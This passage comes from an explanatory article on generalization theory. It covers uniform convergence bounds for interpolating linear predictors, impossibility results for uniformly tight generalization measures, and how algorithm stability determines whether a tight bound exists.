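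Both conditions are necessary. Without a limit on the norm, the class includes interpolating predictors with large errors. If the training error need not be zero, the largest gap over the norm ball grows indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues proved this for two-sided bounds and conjectured it for one-sided ones. Ebtekar and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2026 for problems with at least one signal feature.

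Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the positive result to linear regression with normally distributed inputs in general. With high probability, every predictor of norm at most B that fits the training data exactly satisfies

expected squared error on new data ≤ (1 + a small term) × B² × E‖x‖² / n,

provided B is at least the norm of the true weights. When overfitting is benign, the shortest interpolating solution has a norm of about σ√(n/E‖x‖²). Putting this in for B makes the right-hand side about σ², which is the correct answer. The norm grows as √n, yet the bound is tight, so a growing norm alone does not make a norm-based bound useless.

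The factor in front has to be very close to 1. If it were 2, the bound would be 2σ² no matter how much data were available. An earlier bound of this form holds for much more general data, but Zhou and colleagues put its factor at 200,000 times (ln n)³. Norm-based bounds for deep networks also have constants and logarithms well above 1, so even a bound with the right norm could not explain benign overfitting exactly.

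The proof relies on normally distributed inputs, and Koehler and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other distributions. The closest neural-network result they discuss, by Yang and colleagues, is for random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are set randomly and not trained. For these models, uniform convergence over interpolating predictors gives a non-vacuous bound but does not show that the error reaches its lowest possible value.

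These replies refute the broad claim that worst-case guarantees over a class cannot explain learning when a model fits noisy data perfectly, but they do not provide a small bound for a trained deep network. In 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues still call it unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks avoid overfitting.

### Can one bound be tight for every task?

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns a method of proof. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) study all bounds computed from only the training set and the learned function, however they are proved. They call such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every training algorithm and every data distribution, and they prove that no uniformly tight bound exists in the overparameterised setting.

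Suppose a class of functions can label d points in every possible way, the data are uniform over those points, and the training set contains at most d/2 examples. At least half the points then remain unseen. Compare two situations:

- The algorithm happens to favour the true function and returns it, so the test error is 0%.
- The algorithm fits the training examples and labels the unseen points at random. It gets about half of them wrong, so the test error is at least about 25%.

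The training set and the learned function look exactly the same whether the true error is zero or the true labels are random. Any estimate of the test error must therefore be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of these situations. An upper bound must also hold when the labels are random, so it is at least 25% even when the true error is zero. Gastpar and colleagues' theorem gives the same limit of about 1/8 and shows that any estimator fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

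They argue that this result applies to bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, as well as to PAC-Bayes measures of flatness, but acknowledge that researchers may disagree. The result does not apply to validation sets, which provide information beyond the training set and the learned function.

The theorem allows a bound to be tight on natural images and loose elsewhere. Most of the distributions it covers have labels with no pattern, and nobody needs a tight guarantee for those. A compression bound, for example, is valid for every distribution but tight only where a short description fits the data well. However, the theorem implies that researchers cannot establish tightness without an assumption about the data or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions openly.

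### Which training algorithms allow tight bounds?

Knowing the learning algorithm can make its test error much easier to predict. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function has a test error close to its training error, by Hoeffding's inequality. But that algorithm learns nothing, and Gastpar and colleagues prove that for some classes of functions there is a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how predictable its error is.

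Parity functions show how this works. A parity function takes a fixed subset of the input bits and returns whether the number of 1s among them is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With few examples, many parity functions fit the training set, and an algorithm that learns well from so little data must favour some of them over others. The error can be 0% if the true function is one it favours, but otherwise the algorithm returns the wrong parity function and the error is 50%. The training data can be identical in the two cases, so even with complete knowledge of the algorithm, any estimate of its error will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

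The uncertainty increases with the number of classes. For the corresponding linear functions with 11 possible labels, two different functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, and the limit rises to about 45 points. These examples matter for neural networks because some architectures trained with SGD provably learn suitable sets of parity functions. An algorithm can therefore perform very well on the tasks it is biased towards even though nobody can certify this from the training data alone.

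The trade-off does not affect all algorithms. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask whether, for a given family of distributions, some function of the training set estimates the test error to within ε for most distributions and most training sets. If so, adding ε to the estimate gives an upper bound at most 2ε too large. They prove that such an estimate exists if the algorithm is sufficiently loss-stable, meaning that small changes to the training set hardly affect the algorithm's loss. It does not exist for algorithms with certain inductive biases that make them unstable, as with the parity functions. Whether the estimate exists depends on how much the algorithm's loss can still vary once the training set is known.

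Two papers from late 2026 treat this as part of the wider problem of estimating the probability of an event that depends on the data. In *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026), the event is that the trained classifier gets a new example wrong. One solution is to train without each example in turn and test on it, which works if removing one example changes the result little. *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* (2026) drops this stability condition, but its guarantees depend on the number of possible inputs.

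The impossibility result for known algorithms applies only to much smaller training sets than the result for unknown ones. The 2025 construction by Gastpar and colleagues requires the number of training examples to be at most √d/10, where d is the VC dimension. With d = 1,000,000, the limit is 100 examples, while the 2023 theorem for bounds that ignore the algorithm applies up to 500,000.
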